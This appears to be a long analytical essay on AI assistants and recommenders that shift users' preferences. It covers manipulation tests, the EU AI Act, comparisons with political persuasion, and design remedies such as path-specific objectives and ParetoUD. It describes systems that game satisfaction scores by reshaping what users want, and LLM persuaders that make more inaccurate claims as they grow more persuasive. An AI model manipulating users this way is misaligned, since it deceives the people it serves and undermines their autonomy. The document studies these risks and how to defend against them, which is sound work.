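The table shows how each test applies to Alice's two cases, assuming that the assistant calmed her with reassurance rather than medical evidence, and that nobody told her its training had favoured reassurance.

| Test | The assistant | The coach |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation | Help |
| Influence by something other than reasons | Manipulation | Manipulation |
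| Inducing a faulty belief, desire or emotion | Unclear | Help |
| Indifference to the person's reasons | Manipulation | Unclear |
| Harm | Unclear | Help |
| Consent through meta-preferences | Manipulation | Help |
| Approval beforehand | Manipulation | Help |
| Approval afterwards | Help | Help |
| History of the preference | Manipulation | Help |
| Influence incentive | Manipulation | Manipulation |

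Whether the assistant induced something faulty depends on whether Alice's worries were reasonable, which the story leaves open. It is unclear whether the assistant harmed her, because her health may suffer even though she feels better. It is also unclear whether the coach passes Klenk's test, because the coach chose the tastings for their effect, but the tastings also let Alice find out for herself what vegetables are like. The assistant fails the history test because Alice would have resisted the change if she had seen it happening, though she might not mind it if asked now.

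Some of the verdicts change if Alice's worries were exaggerated and the assistant calmed her with sound medical evidence, because it would then have influenced her through good reasons. But Klenk's test would still count against the assistant if its training had favoured the evidence only because it pleased her. Some people will think this too harsh on a system that told her the truth, while others will point out that the assistant would have told her something false if that had pleased her more.

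The tests that clearly separate help from manipulation are hidden influence, consent, approval beforehand and history. All four depend on what Alice knew or wanted before the change. A better reason to rely on her earlier judgement than its authenticity is that the assistant had no part in forming it. If Infante and colleagues are right, the earlier Alice was no more authentic than the later one. The assistant did influence her later approval, so that approval is suspect even if it is correct, like the decisions of a referee paid by one of the teams.

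This reason gives the earlier Alice the authority to object to what the assistant does to her, but it doesn't make her right about food. It also gets weaker the longer people live with assistants. Someone who has used one since childhood may have no adult preferences that formed without it, and so no independent earlier self to consult.

### The legal test in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems outright. The 2021 draft, which Franklin and colleagues quote, covered subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. The final version of Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, is broader. For the prohibition to apply, a case must meet all of these conditions:

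1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The test combines several of the philosophical tests. Subliminal techniques are hidden by definition, impairing an informed decision interferes with reason, and harm is a separate requirement. A regulator does not have to prove that anyone intended the effect, because the effect itself is enough.

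The European Commission published guidelines on the prohibition in February 2025. They are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's autonomy. Under the guidelines, the prohibition can also apply to a system that nobody designed to manipulate. Such a system may have picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learned them because they win good ratings from people. This matters for assistants because "purposefully" might otherwise seem to exclude anything a model learned by itself.

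The main criticism of the law, as it applies to preference change, is that it protects behaviour and decisions but not preferences. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposed adding preferences to the text, but the final article refers only to behaviour. This gap may be small in practice, because people usually act on a new preference eventually, although by then it may be hard to trace the act back to the system.

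The requirement that a decision be impaired may leave a larger gap. Suppose Alice's assistant told her nothing false and hid no facts about food, but gradually made her care less about her health through friendly conversations. When she orders a burger, she knows what is in it and what it may do to her, and she still wants it. A lawyer could argue that the assistant impaired her earlier decisions about whose advice to trust, or that its methods were deceptive because she didn't know what its training had rewarded. But her decision to order the burger looks informed, so a court might well find that the prohibition does not apply. The article is also unlikely to prohibit what the coach did, since she explained her methods and did Alice no harm.

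## Political influence on voters as a comparison

A political candidate can win an election by offering voters what they already want or by persuading them to want what the candidate offers. Democracies have long lived with such persuasion, so an AI system that shapes its user's wants may not be doing anything new.

Russell touched on politics in 2022 when he compared machines with culture and propaganda, which he said mould what people want so that they comply with "existing power structures". He did not mention politicians courting voters. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* compares a machine with an employee, but notes that the machine has no interests of its own. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compared feed algorithms with advertisers, who try to turn people into customers for what they sell. He called advertising "a very blunt instrument" because it is not customised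 to the individual.

According to *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a reader's review of Stuart Russell's 2019 book, Russell disparages elections as a system in which each person contributes "one byte of information" every few years. A vote between two candidates carries even less, a single bit, or an eighth of a byte. A government therefore learns little from elections about what voters want or which of its efforts changed their minds. An assistant that talks to someone every day can learn much more about both.

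### Moving the party or moving the voters

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs placed voters on a line according to the policies they want. The line might run from 0, for people who want the most public spending, to 1, for those who want the least. Each voter supports the nearest party. When two parties compete, the one that gets the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side, wins, so both parties have a reason to move towards the middle. The basic model treats voters' preferences as fixed.

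Patrick Dunleavy objected to the assumption that parties must take voters' preferences as given, first in a 1981 article with Hugh Ward and later in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). He distinguished a *preference-accommodating* strategy, in which a party changes its policies to match what voters want, from a *preference-shaping* one, in which it changes what voters want. A party in government can shape preferences without persuading anyone, by changing the circumstances in which people form their views. For example, from 1980, Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain gave council tenants the right to buy their homes at a discount. A tenant who becomes an owner may start to care about house prices and mortgage rates.

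For example, suppose voters sit evenly along the line, with the median voter at 0.5. One party is at 0.7 and its rival is at 0.4. The voters divide at the midpoint between the parties, 0.55, so the party at 0.7 gets the 45% to the right of that point and loses. It wins only if

m > (p + r) / 2

where m is the median voter's position, p is the party's and r is the rival's.

The party can move to just below 0.6, which brings the midpoint just below 0.5. Or it can stay where it is and shift the voters to the right by slightly more than 0.05, so that the median voter crosses the midpoint. The voters have to move only half as far as the party would, because when one party moves, the midpoint moves half that distance.

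If the party moves, it may lose activists and voters may doubt its sincerity, whereas trying to move the voters means paying for persuasion. Suppose we count these drawbacks as 1 unit for every 0.01 the party moves along the line and 3 units for every 0.01 it moves the voters.

| Strategy | Distance needed | Cost per 0.01 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the party | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |
| Move the voters, at the present price | 0.05 | 3 | 15 |
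| Move the voters, if persuasion becomes cheaper | 0.05 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

At the present price, the party does better to accommodate the voters. If a new technology halves the price of persuasion, the party does better to shape them, even though nobody in it has become less scrupulous. With these positions, shaping the voters is cheaper whenever moving them one step costs less than twice as much as moving the party one step.

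Elections also resemble the scoring rules that rewarded the machine for converting Bob, because voters judge a government by their preferences on polling day, which the government has had several years to influence. Jane Mansbridge, in *Rethinking Representation* (2003), describes legislators who try to please the voters they expect to face at the next election, rather than keep their promises to those who elected them at the last one. She calls this *anticipatory representation* and points out that it gives legislators a reason to change the voters in the meantime.

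### Manufactured will and missing grievances

Downs's model requires voters to have positions of their own. Joseph Schumpeter had already doubted that they do in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He thought the apparent will of the people is largely a "manufactured will", which politicians and interest groups produce much as advertisers produce demand. He concluded that democracy is a method by which leaders compete for votes, rather than a way of carrying out what the people want.

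Schumpeter thought that experience corrects advertising more reliably than it corrects political persuasion. A pretty girl on a poster can't sell a bad cigarette forever, because smokers find out what it tastes like. Voters can rarely try a policy easily and compare it with the alternative. An assistant's influence may be of either kind. If it praises a poor restaurant, its user will find out by eating there. But Alice can't try the life in which she kept worrying about her health, so experience won't correct her assistant's influence in the same way.

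In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes distinguished three ways of having power over people. One group may defeat another in an open dispute, or it may keep the dispute off the agenda. It may also shape what people think and want so that they have no grievance to raise, which Lukes called the *third dimension* of power. Russell made a similar point about propaganda and compliance.

Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls in 1949, but Gary, where a single company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, passed them only in 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation kept the issue quiet with little effort from the company. The case shows how hard it is to prove this kind of power. Residents of Gary may have hated the smoke but kept silent for fear of losing their jobs, in which case the company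 had affected what they said but not what they wanted. James Scott made this objection more generally in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), arguing that people who seem to accept their position often criticise it bitterly in private.

Lukes also needs a way to say what people would have wanted without the influence. He appealed to their real interests, so he faces the same difficulty as any theory that assumes a true underlying preference. That difficulty hardly seems to matter in extreme cases, such as one Russell mentioned in the 80,000 Hours interview. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, clones whom society raises to provide organs accept this as their purpose.

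An experiment in China came closer to measuring a preference that had adapted to censorship. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software for bypassing the state's internet controls. About 1,800 students took part over 18 months. Access alone had almost no effect, because few students used it to read foreign news. When the researchers also temporarily encouraged some students to visit foreign news sites, those students kept reading after the encouragement stopped, and their beliefs and political attitudes changed.

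Censorship had therefore left many students not wanting the news even when they could get it, perhaps because they had never learned what it was worth. Their lack of interest partly reflected a belief about the news, as with Elster's person who moves to the city and learns to like it. But the study measured what people chose to read over many months, which is better evidence of what they wanted than a rating given straight after a conversation.

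### How far campaigns move voters

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them new, on contact such as letters, phone calls, advertisements and visits. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. This suggests that parties cannot easily shift voters along Downs's line through ordinary campaigning.

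There were exceptions. Contact long before election day changed people's answers if researchers asked soon afterwards, but the effect faded before people voted. Campaigns also had some effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular views and the campaign invested heavily in finding the voters who would object to them. Persuasion worked better in primaries and on ballot measures, where people could not rely on a party label.

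Political advertisements have small effects even when researchers measure them promptly. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments with about 34,000 Americans. Seeing an advertisement moved people's ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

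Longer conversations can influence voters more. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla studied canvassers in Miami who talked to voters for about ten minutes. The canvassers asked people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. The voters became more favourable towards transgender people, and the change lasted at least three months. A feeling about a group of people is closer to a want than a belief about a candidate's record is. But canvassers can only influence people who open the door and agree to talk, which limits how many voters a campaign can reach.

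### Voters who follow their party

A party may fail to win over its opponents and still change what its own supporters want, so small campaign effects don't show that voters' preferences are fixed. Gabriel Lenz examined this in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using repeated surveys of the same people. If voters choose a party for its policies, those who disagree with its position on an issue should leave once the issue becomes prominent. Lenz found that this rarely happened. More often, people chose a politician first and then adopted that politician's policy.

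One of his cases was the 2000 American presidential election, when George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. As the campaign publicised the proposal, voters who learned where the candidates stood tended to shift their own opinion toward that of the candidate they already preferred.

Surveys can't fully rule out other causes, but later experiments support the conclusion. For *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017), Broockman and Daniel Butler persuaded American state legislators to send letters about their policy positions to randomly chosen constituents. Constituents often moved towards their legislator's position, even when the letter gave little justification for it. Learning that the legislator disagreed with them didn't make them think worse of him.

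Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard found a similar pattern in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021). They interviewed the same voters before and after major Danish parties abruptly reversed their positions on welfare benefits. Supporters of those parties quickly moved in the new direction, including people who had previously held the opposite view.

In the small example on the line, this evidence suggests that a party moving from 0.7 to 0.6 may bring many of its supporters along, so accommodating the median voter can also change other voters' views. The evidence also suggests that someone who has relied on an assistant for years is more like a supporter hearing from her own party than an undecided voter hearing from a stranger. She may adopt the assistant's suggestions without needing much argument.

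A voter can, however, follow her party without wanting something new. If she knows little about pension finance, she may treat her party as an adviser with similar goals. When it changes its policy, she concludes that the new policy serves those goals better. Her belief has changed, but she still wants a secure old age. She could give the same answers in the Danish survey if she had instead come to care less about security.

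### Partisan television

Television reaches people for longer than a campaign does. Fox News, a conservative American channel, spread unevenly across cable networks in the late 1990s. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used this uneven spread in *The Fox News Effect* (2007) to estimate that the channel's arrival in a town raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. People also watch channels with low numbers slightly more, so Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used Fox's position in the cable line-up to estimate its influence. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), they estimated that an extra two and a half minutes of Fox a week raised the Republican share by 0.3 points among viewers who watched because of the channel's position.

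These effects are larger than those of most campaign contact, and they could have decided a very close election. But both studies rely on differences between places to identify the cause, and neither can show whether viewers wanted different policies or had learned different facts.

For *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), Broockman and Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox viewers and paid some of them, chosen at random, to watch the rival channel CNN for up to seven hours a week during September 2020. Those viewers learned about events that Fox had covered less, and some of their political attitudes became more moderate. When the payments stopped, most of them went back to Fox, and the changes largely disappeared.

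The result fits two explanations. Viewers may have had stable preferences that CNN barely changed, or Fox may have kept renewing attitudes that would otherwise fade, as an AI assistant used daily might. The Fox viewers at least had another channel to switch to, whose journalists had an incentive to report what Fox left out.

### AI in the politician's role

Several recent experiments have used a language model as a campaigner. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues asked people to discuss an election with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election, and about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections.

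On a 100-point scale, the model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. The effect of an advertisement in Coppock and colleagues' experiments was 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or just over 1 point if that scale is stretched to 100.

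The models persuaded mainly by offering facts and evidence, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers kept them from using these. Some of their factual claims were wrong, and in all three countries the models that supported candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims than those that supported candidates on the left.

Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues ran a much larger study in Britain, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, 2025). It involved 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants said how far they agreed with a policy statement, talked to a model that argued for one side, and then answered again. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. About a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

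Tailoring arguments to what the model knew about the participant added less than one point on average. Training models to persuade raised their effect by up to 51%, and instructions about how to argue raised it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with information. The most persuasive combination produced an average shift of about 16 points, but roughly 30% of the model's factual claims were inaccurate. Methods that made a model more persuasive generally also made it less accurate.

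In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are important because most earlier results measured only what people said. In the Google DeepMind experiments, however, Gemini had no more effect on donations than printed cards did.

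These experiments establish that a model can move political attitudes more than most campaign material does, at least when someone pays attention to it. Researchers chose the topics, assigned the model its side and recruited people who had agreed to take part. A real campaign would first have to persuade voters to talk to its chatbot for ten minutes. Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero comes from real elections, where there are distractions, rival messages and a delay before the vote. Comparing it directly with an immediate shift in a survey would exaggerate the difference between machines and people. As with the Danish surveys, researchers also can't tell from a rating of agreement whether persuasion changed what people wanted or only what they believed.

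### What restrains a politician

The politician's incentive is much like the machine's, so any reassurance in the comparison has to come from the conditions in which politicians work.

Political parties have rivals. In the small example, if the party at 0.7 moves the median voter to 0.55, the party at 0.4 can spend money to move her back. The contest may be wasteful and dishonest, but voters hear both sides. An assistant's maker also has rivals, and a dissatisfied user can switch to one, but no rival is in the conversation to contradict what the assistant tells her. Competition is also a weak check on preference manipulation, because a user whose wants have shifted to suit her assistant is satisfied with it and has no reason to leave.

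Politicians speak in public, so a candidate who promises farmers one thing and city dwellers another risks having a journalist compare the two speeches. An assistant can give each of a million people a different message, and nobody sees more than one of them. Campaigns already tailor some of their messages through door-to-door visits and targeted advertisements, so the difference is one of degree. Still, a canvasser visits perhaps once before an election and rarely learns whether the visit worked.

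In a 2022 interview with the World Economic Forum (2022), Russell stressed how continuous machine influence can be. He said that nudging someone hundreds of times a day for days on end can move their beliefs, preferences and opinions "a long way". This is plausible, but the persuasion experiments can't show how far. Suppose one conversation moves a person 8 points and 40% of the shift survives a month. If she has one such conversation every month and each has the full effect, the shift builds up to

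8 + 8 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.4² + … = 8 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 13 points

If she has a conversation every day, and the shift fades at the same rate, the same calculation gives about 266 points on a scale that ends at 100. So each daily conversation can't have the full effect, presumably because arguments become familiar and the people who are easy to persuade have already moved. Nobody has measured how much of the effect remains after the first few weeks.

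Politicians can influence voters, but someone else counts the votes and decides whether they won. By contrast, a company that runs an assistant usually chooses how to measure its success, collects the data and decides what to publish. The assistant can also use the data to become more influential. In the British study, the researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and had the assistant send that reply. This made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. A campaign can test slogans in a similar way, but it has to wait for polls, whereas an assistant gets evidence from every reply its user types.

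None of these restraints stops politicians from shaping preferences, as the Danish voters show. Elections may do little to protect preferences, since a government has influenced the voters who judge it. But when elections work, they guarantee that people can remove a government after changing their minds for some other reason, such as a recession or a better opponent.

Politics without those restraints may be the closer comparison. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni, Yuyu Chen and colleagues studied a new school curriculum that China introduced in different provinces at different times. They surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and found that those taught under the new curriculum viewed China's system of government more favourably and free markets more sceptically, as the government had intended. The influence was slow, official and part of everyday life, and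 no opposing party could supply its own textbooks. Even there, the textbooks were public and the same for every student in a province, so outsiders could read them and compare students who had used them with students who had not.

Machines also differ from politicians in where they push people. A party usually pulls everyone towards its own position or interests, so observers know which direction of change to look for. A machine scored on user satisfaction has no position of its own. Its score rises when it moves each user towards whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy in that user's case, so one user might become more cautious and another more reckless, and their average might not change. Studies of political influence mostly look for average shifts and could miss this, as could the experiments on feed algorithms.

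### Leadership that forms preferences

Some democratic theorists think that shaping voters' preferences is part of a politician's job. Many people have no settled view on pension finance or planning law until someone presents them with a choice. Lisa Disch argues in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011) that representatives help to form the groups and preferences they then claim to represent. Campaigners for women's suffrage set out to change what people wanted, and few people would now call that manipulation.

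Britain's abolition of the death penalty is a harder case. Parliament suspended hanging for murder in 1965, although most of the public supported the death penalty. The British Social Attitudes survey first found support below half in 2014. Politicians may have led public opinion, or older supporters may have died and younger people grown up with different views. People will be tempted to call the change leadership if they approve of it, so using that word doesn't settle whether the influence was legitimate.

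Mansbridge offers a test that depends less on the result. Roughly, a representative educates voters if he argues on the merits and changes their views in ways that serve their interests, and manipulates them if he does neither. It is easier to tell whether he argued on the merits than whether he served their interests, for the same reasons that harm was hard to judge in Alice's case. Disch looks instead at whether a political system lets people contest and revise what their representatives tell them. By her standard, the same speech could be acceptable in a country with a free press and objectionable in one without.

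In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell proposed that machines learn people's meta-preferences about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable. Electoral law already reflects some of these judgements for politics. Many democracies allow passionate speeches and misleading slogans but forbid buying votes, and require campaigns to disclose who paid for an advertisement. The rules are crude, and politicians have helped to write them, but voters have had generations to argue about them, compared with only a few years to consider what an AI assistant should be allowed to do.

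The defence of political leadership also depends on the politician's role. He stands for office by telling people what he thinks they should want, and they can choose someone else. Someone who asks an assistant to plan her meals has not asked for that kind of leadership. She could ask for it by agreeing to a stated aim and method, as Alice did with her coach. The defence would not cover an assistant that took on a leader's role without being asked, even if its arguments were sound and its user ended up better off.

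## Designs that limit the incentive

An AI assistant has no elections or rivals to restrain it, so limits on its influence over its user have to come from its design or its overseers. Designers can shorten the system's planning horizon, change how its score is calculated, penalize it for changing the user's preferences, or forbid such changes. Someone has to set the limit in each case, and the limit may fail if the system can influence where it is set.

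### Shortening the horizon

A myopic feed would gain nothing from converting the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues (2024) add that training can't teach a system any form of influence that takes longer than its horizon.

Scoring a system only on the user's next reaction limits its incentive to change the user's preferences over time, but also makes it less useful. An AI language tutor scored this way has no incentive to set a dull exercise that will help the pupil next month.

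A short horizon also does not prevent influence that brings an immediate reward. Suppose a reader scores a misleading headline 9 and an honest article 6, but after falling for the headline trusts the feed less and scores everything 2. A myopic feed picks the headline. A feed that plans three steps ahead picks honest articles, which total 18, while the headline leads to a total of 13. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, a myopic feed will keep showing him conspiracy theories because he enjoys each one now.

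A company can also bring the long horizon back unintentionally if it trains an assistant on single replies, tests several versions, and keeps whichever one retains the most users after six months. That choice favours slow influence, much as copying the most successful recommenders did in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. The machine can't change the horizon by influencing the user, because she doesn't control it, but the company does and may have a commercial reason to change it.

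### Scoring by the original user's clicks

Carey and colleagues suggest scoring a feed on predicted clicks instead of real ones. In the causal diagram of an ordinary feed, the posts affect the reader's opinions, and her opinions affect her clicks, which are the score. Designers can't remove the first link, because anything she reads may affect her, but they can remove the second by using the clicks a model predicts from her opinions at the start. Her opinions may still change, but the change no longer affects the score.

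For the reader with moderate opinions, the angry posts led the balanced ones by 8 to 6 in real clicks. The balanced posts lead by 6 to 5 in predicted clicks, because the prediction does not account for how she would change.

The prediction must not accidentally include the change in the user's preferences. If the model learns from people who read 20 posts in a row, its data will describe readers already affected by the earlier posts. Carey and colleagues propose a model that treats posts as independent of one another, or one that learns by showing each user a single post. The second option would ignore most of a platform's data. They also warn about proxies. If the score included minutes per visit, and angry people stayed longer, the feed would again score higher by making the user angry.

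Even with a perfect prediction, the feed has two weaknesses. It keeps serving the reader's old interests after she has developed new ones for her own reasons. And if she had clicked on 7 angry posts to begin with, it would show her angry posts and make her angrier, even though it would gain nothing from her anger.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend this idea to systems that make a series of decisions. They call part of a situation *delicate* if it is easy to damage on purpose and it is hard to say what it should be like. A user's preferences are an example, since few designers would want to specify which political views users should hold. So the method removes the machine's reward for using the delicate part as a means to something else, and doesn't score that part directly.

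Picture a diagram with the machine's action on the left and its score on the right. One path between them runs through ordinary matters, such as whether a reader finds the service reliable. The other runs through her preferences. When designers calculate the score, they cut the arrows that lead from the machine's action into her preferences, and fill in the preferences she would have had if the machine had taken some default action. The machine then chooses the action a that maximises

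E[ U(a, Z_default) ]

where U is the total score and Z_default stands for those filled-in preferences. Everything else in the calculation responds to a as usual.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a machine whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and the machine can push the person into a river. An ordinary machine pushes the person and scores 10. A path-specific machine calculates as if the person would stay put whatever the machine did, so it assigns no value to the short way and takes the long way.

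The researchers then made the machine act at random one time in ten. When it pushed the person in by accident, it took the short way, which they consider sensible flexibility. This flexibility is less welcome in a feed, because a feed with no incentive to make someone angry would still exploit anger caused by a divorce or by the feed's own accidental actions.

Designers can choose the default by simulating a policy they trust, writing a rule for how preferences usually develop, or holding the preferences fixed. None is easy to check, because an experiment can't show how a user would respond to today's posts with the tastes she would have had if she had seen different posts. A calculation over more than one step needs a simulator or strong assumptions.

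Farquhar and colleagues tested all three defaults in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, with 100 runs. Each slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moves the recommenders to different audiences at every step, slowed the drift at first but increased it later, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

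Tastes still drifted under all three defaults. In this simulation people come to like whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them. The method is safe only if preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses the right spots but not when it is handled carelessly. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable because people already face influence from many directions. The Danish voters who followed their parties make this less certain, at least when the influence comes from a source people trust. Proving that preferences are stable is much harder than showing that they are unstable, which takes only one example.

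Designers also have to decide how often to update the default. If they reset it to the user's current tastes before each decision, the default will include every change the machine has caused so far. If they never update it, the machine will keep serving the user's old tastes even after those tastes have changed.

### Penalties, budgets and baselines

A penalty leaves the machine's reward for changing the user in place but subtracts from its total reward when the user changes. It can therefore discourage changes that are side effects as well as those the machine gains from. In simulation, Carroll and colleagues' penalty kept users' tastes closer to the chosen baselines but reduced engagement by about 30%.

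In the same 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose a less demanding use for such measurements. Before releasing a new recommender, a company could use past data to predict how it would change users, and have people investigate any large departure from the baseline. A false alarm would then lead only to an investigation, whereas an automatic penalty would deprive users of a harmless service.

A machine will accept a penalty if it gains enough in return. Kanwal and Tran propose a fixed budget instead. At each step, designers estimate the gap between the user's expected preferences with the machine and her expected preferences under a baseline. The budget is

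gap₀ + gap₁ + gap₂ + … ≤ B, with every single gap at most δ

Someone has to choose the limits B and δ. A music service that keeps a listener's taste half a point from the baseline for 20 sessions uses 10 units of its budget. Moving her taste by 5 points for two sessions also uses 10 units, so the budget needs δ as well.

The proposal has two technical problems. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, which the machine could open in one step. They also compare expected preferences. If preferences are numbers and the gap is the distance between their averages, a machine equally likely to push someone to either extreme could show no gap. Measuring the whole spread of possible outcomes would fix this second problem.

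The choice of baseline is a deeper problem. Suppose a man now places 5 bets a week and would come to place 10 without any assistant. One assistant helps him cut down to 2, and another encourages him until he places 18. Both have moved him 8 bets from the baseline, so they count equally against the budget. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for addiction, and suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for education. Designers who choose any of these baselines are making a value judgement about how the person ought to develop.

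The machine may also influence the baseline, the preferences users would have had without the service. Researchers would probably estimate this baseline from people who don't use the service. Once nearly everyone uses it or talks to people who do, there may be nobody left whose preferences it hasn't affected.

### Eight scoring rules compared

These remedies differ mainly in whose judgement they count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities by working out the best policy under each in small examples. The table covers the original Bob, the would-be poet and the tired Diana. When policies tie, the paper lists the least desirable.

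| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | The would-be poet | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | Converts him | Makes him write until the last step | Nudges her |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him write | Leaves her alone |
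| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the machine | Leaves him alone | Makes him write | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the machine may not alter how their preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him write | Leaves her alone |
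| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

No general rule here would make the machine leave Bob and the poet alone but get Diana off the sofa, because Bob's and Diana's numbers are identical. Under the privileged reward, designers could get all three results by picking the original Bob, the disillusioned poet and the energetic Diana. But they would have to decide each case by hand, which isn't possible for an assistant with millions of users and no fixed list of topics.

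Scoring by natural shifts avoids freezing a person's preferences as they were when the person first used the machine, but it abandons the aim of helping people improve beyond where they were already heading. The constrained rule is stricter because it forbids the machine to alter the natural development of those preferences at all. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only policy this rule counts as best.

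### The writer's curse

The poet's case, which Carroll and colleagues call the *writer's curse*, shows why respecting a person's original wish may not be enough. Suppose his original ambition gives each day of writing 10 points. After 100 days, the total by that measure is 1,000, but he has come to hate writing and has scored the same days at −1,000.

Final reward does no better. The machine makes him write until the last step and then lets him stop, and he seems to regain his old ambition in time to look back on the poetry with approval. The machine's choice of when to let him stop determines which preferences he judges it by.

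A second example in the paper shows the machine changing a wish to fulfil it. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. His assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and he then drinks two. By his original standard, this is a complete success and scores 0 instead of −1. But he now worries about his health and still misses his target, so he scores his situation at −5.

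Letting the later person cancel the original wish would rescue the poet. It would also let Alice cancel her request for healthy food after her assistant had changed her mind. Whether the earlier or the later person should decide seems to depend on why the change happened, and none of the eight rules takes this into account.

### Giving every version a veto

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid choosing between versions of a person. The "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*. A policy π has this property if

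EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward by the judgement of the person in condition θ. A condition is reachable if some policy could bring it about. Among the policies that pass, the machine must pick one that is *Pareto efficient*, which means that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

The rule allows some kinds of influence. Suppose a shy pupil rates having a lesson at 2 and not having one at 1. Lessons make her keen, and she then rates having a lesson at 8 and not having one at 0. She prefers having the lesson both before and after the change, so the tutor may teach her even though teaching changes what she wants.

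The rule does not allow Bob's feed the same freedom. Over ten steps, the original Bob scores inaction at 100. If the feed shows him one conspiracy theory and does nothing in the other nine steps, he scores that at 90 − 100, or −10, so he vetoes it. Inaction always passes because the rule compares it with itself, so it may be the only policy left whenever two versions disagree sharply. Kanwal and Tran expect this to happen often in real life. Carroll and colleagues reply in effect that if some version of the user would reject anything the system could do, its designers should reconsider whether to build it.

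The rule can also be too permissive. For the water drinker, the paper lists the best policy under ParetoUD as frightening him into aiming for three units, and marks this result as hard to assess. The rule seems to allow this because each version of him has a fixed level of worry, whatever he drinks, and prefers two units to one. No version's preferences cover whether he would rather have stayed calm.

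To apply ParetoUD, designers need to know how every reachable version of a user would judge the machine. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from other people who are already in each condition, assuming that people in the same condition judge alike. For example, the designers of a video feed might ask people who already believe conspiracy theories what they think of conspiracy videos. If the designers fix the list of versions in advance, the machine can't remove a veto by changing the user. But they may leave out a version they didn't expect anyone to become.

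### Learning how people want to change

Ashton and Franklin object that the methods based on original preferences, baselines and causal paths all ignore whether the user welcomes the change. They propose that the system learn the user's meta-preferences instead. It would ask for consent before a change, tell users what it has inferred about their tastes, and let them correct it. For example, if a recommender infers from someone's recent viewing that she loves 1970s musicals, it could show her the films it based this on. If she disagrees, it would treat those viewings as exceptions.

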